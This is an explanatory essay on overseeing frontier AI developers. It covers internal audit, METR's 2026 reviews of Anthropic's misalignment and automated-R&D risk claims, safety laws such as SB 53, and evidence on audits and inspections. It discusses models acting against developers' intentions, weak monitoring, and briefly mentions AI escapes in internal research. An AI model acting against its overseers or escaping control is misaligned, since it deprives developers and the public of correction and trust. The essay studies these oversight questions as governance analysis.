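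Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed internal audit for AI developers. In his version of the "three lines of defence" model, the teams that build AI systems manage the risks of their own work, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. In a 2023 paper, he argued that the auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor at ATG could have asked how many hours of cabin video managers had reviewed in the past month, and told the board that ATG kept no such count.

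Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that audits slow work down, and that they depend on auditors who are able and willing to find problems. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice are still expected to assign similar roles, including someone to provide assurance that the risk work is adequate.

Auditors can easily end up focusing on whatever is simplest to check. They may confirm that a test took place without asking whether the testers had enough time. In the most useful audits, they would start with a safeguard the company relies on and try to show that it doesn't work.

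### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some developers now let outsiders review their safety claims, because a board can ignore its own auditors. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026, and its reviews show both the value and the limits of the practice.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version, so the review had at least some effect on what the company was willing to say.

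On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

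This resembles ATG's return to the road at 25 mph, when the cars were safer mainly because they were slow. If METR is right, Anthropic's safeguards will have to improve as its models do, even if nothing goes wrong.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The employee-level access that METR received in October was much better. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had this access and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

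Better access led to a more uncomfortable finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic both sets that threshold and judges whether a model has reached it, so an outsider's disagreement is useful. But readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

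Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are real weaknesses, but a captured reviewer would be unlikely to write that a client's report failed to support its conclusion. The lack of authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a safeguard is weak but can't make Anthropic fix it.

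Government inspectors can also become too close to the companies they inspect. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to supervisors working inside banks. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to banks. A legal right to work inside a company therefore doesn't guarantee that inspectors will challenge it.

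### What the law requires

Laws now cover some of what METR does by agreement. The table shows the main ones in December 2026, with one federal bill.

| Measure | Status | Duties on developers | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents |
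| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Left to the state's general labour law |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Employees and contractors who report breaches |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | None | Employees and contractors, including when they report dangers that break no law |

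SB 53 addresses several of the failures around Miller's email, which seven executives and lawyers never answered. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and brief its directors on the reports every quarter. The law also helps when a worker and a company dispute a dismissal, as Ryan Kelley and Uber did. If a worker shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

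But the protection is narrow. It covers reports that the developer has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an AI worker who foresaw a single death like Herzberg's might not be protected. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR, an outside evaluator, and the law would probably not protect an employee in that position.

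SB 53 also places a weak check on removing safeguards. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, which the company explained openly.

Companies write their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold developers to account, and assess what twelve of them commit companies to do. If a law punishes companies for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to commit to less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers released models but covers internal use only in some cases, and the escapes of 2026 happened in internal research.

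Enforcement has barely begun. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. California sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages, whereas the NTSB got much more information from Uber.

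### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because its competitors would not stop. A rule that binds every developer would remove that reason, which is the best argument for legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now makes a version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

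Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He was accusing a leading company of wanting rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Some of the proposals could put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, because a long risk report costs a small company about as much to write as it costs a large one. Others would not, because monitoring costs rise with the amount of computing a company does, and a compulsory wait mostly hurts whoever is ahead. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California did by placing the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

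Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little, mainly because of a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law at all, because of the state laws it would displace.

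The burden of proof is the more serious weakness. Nobody could have shown a court in early 2018 that an ATG car was about to kill someone, but it would have been easy to show that the company had no safety plan. A regulator that can stop work over a missing safeguard has something to check. OpenAI has backed two Californian bills that would help with such checks, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. In the same statement, it also called for mandatory national rules.

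### Do formal systems change decisions?

Sceptics doubt that these measures do much. The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", such as forms, audits and meetings, from the safety of the work itself. They argue that companies keep adding procedures that contribute nothing to safety and rarely remove them. A frontier AI developer could employ hundreds of people to write risk reports without those reports ever delaying a release.

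The evidence for surgical checklists is mixed. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a short checklist. When the Canadian province of Ontario told all its hospitals to use one, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been chance. The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve, but another likely reason is that many staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

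A 2012 RAND study tested the sceptics' claim more directly. California requires every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries. When state inspectors cited employers merely for lacking the document, injuries did not clearly fall. When inspectors looked further and cited employers for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors did this in only about 5% of inspections.

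Inspection can also work without a prior complaint. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs. These studies concern ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count, so they can't show how well inspections would prevent a rare disaster at an AI company. Still, they suggest that the sceptics are right about unchecked paperwork but not about formal systems in general.

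A developer could show whether its safety function influences decisions by publishing how often its reviews change them. If, for illustration, each proposal had a 10% chance of deserving rejection, a competent reviewer who saw 50 proposals would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding none to reject (0.9⁵⁰). A perfect approval record could also mean that teams fix their proposals before submitting them, so the company would need to count those fixes too, along with the launches it delayed and the times its leaders overruled the safety staff. OpenAI has named one model it held back, but it has not published how often its leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.
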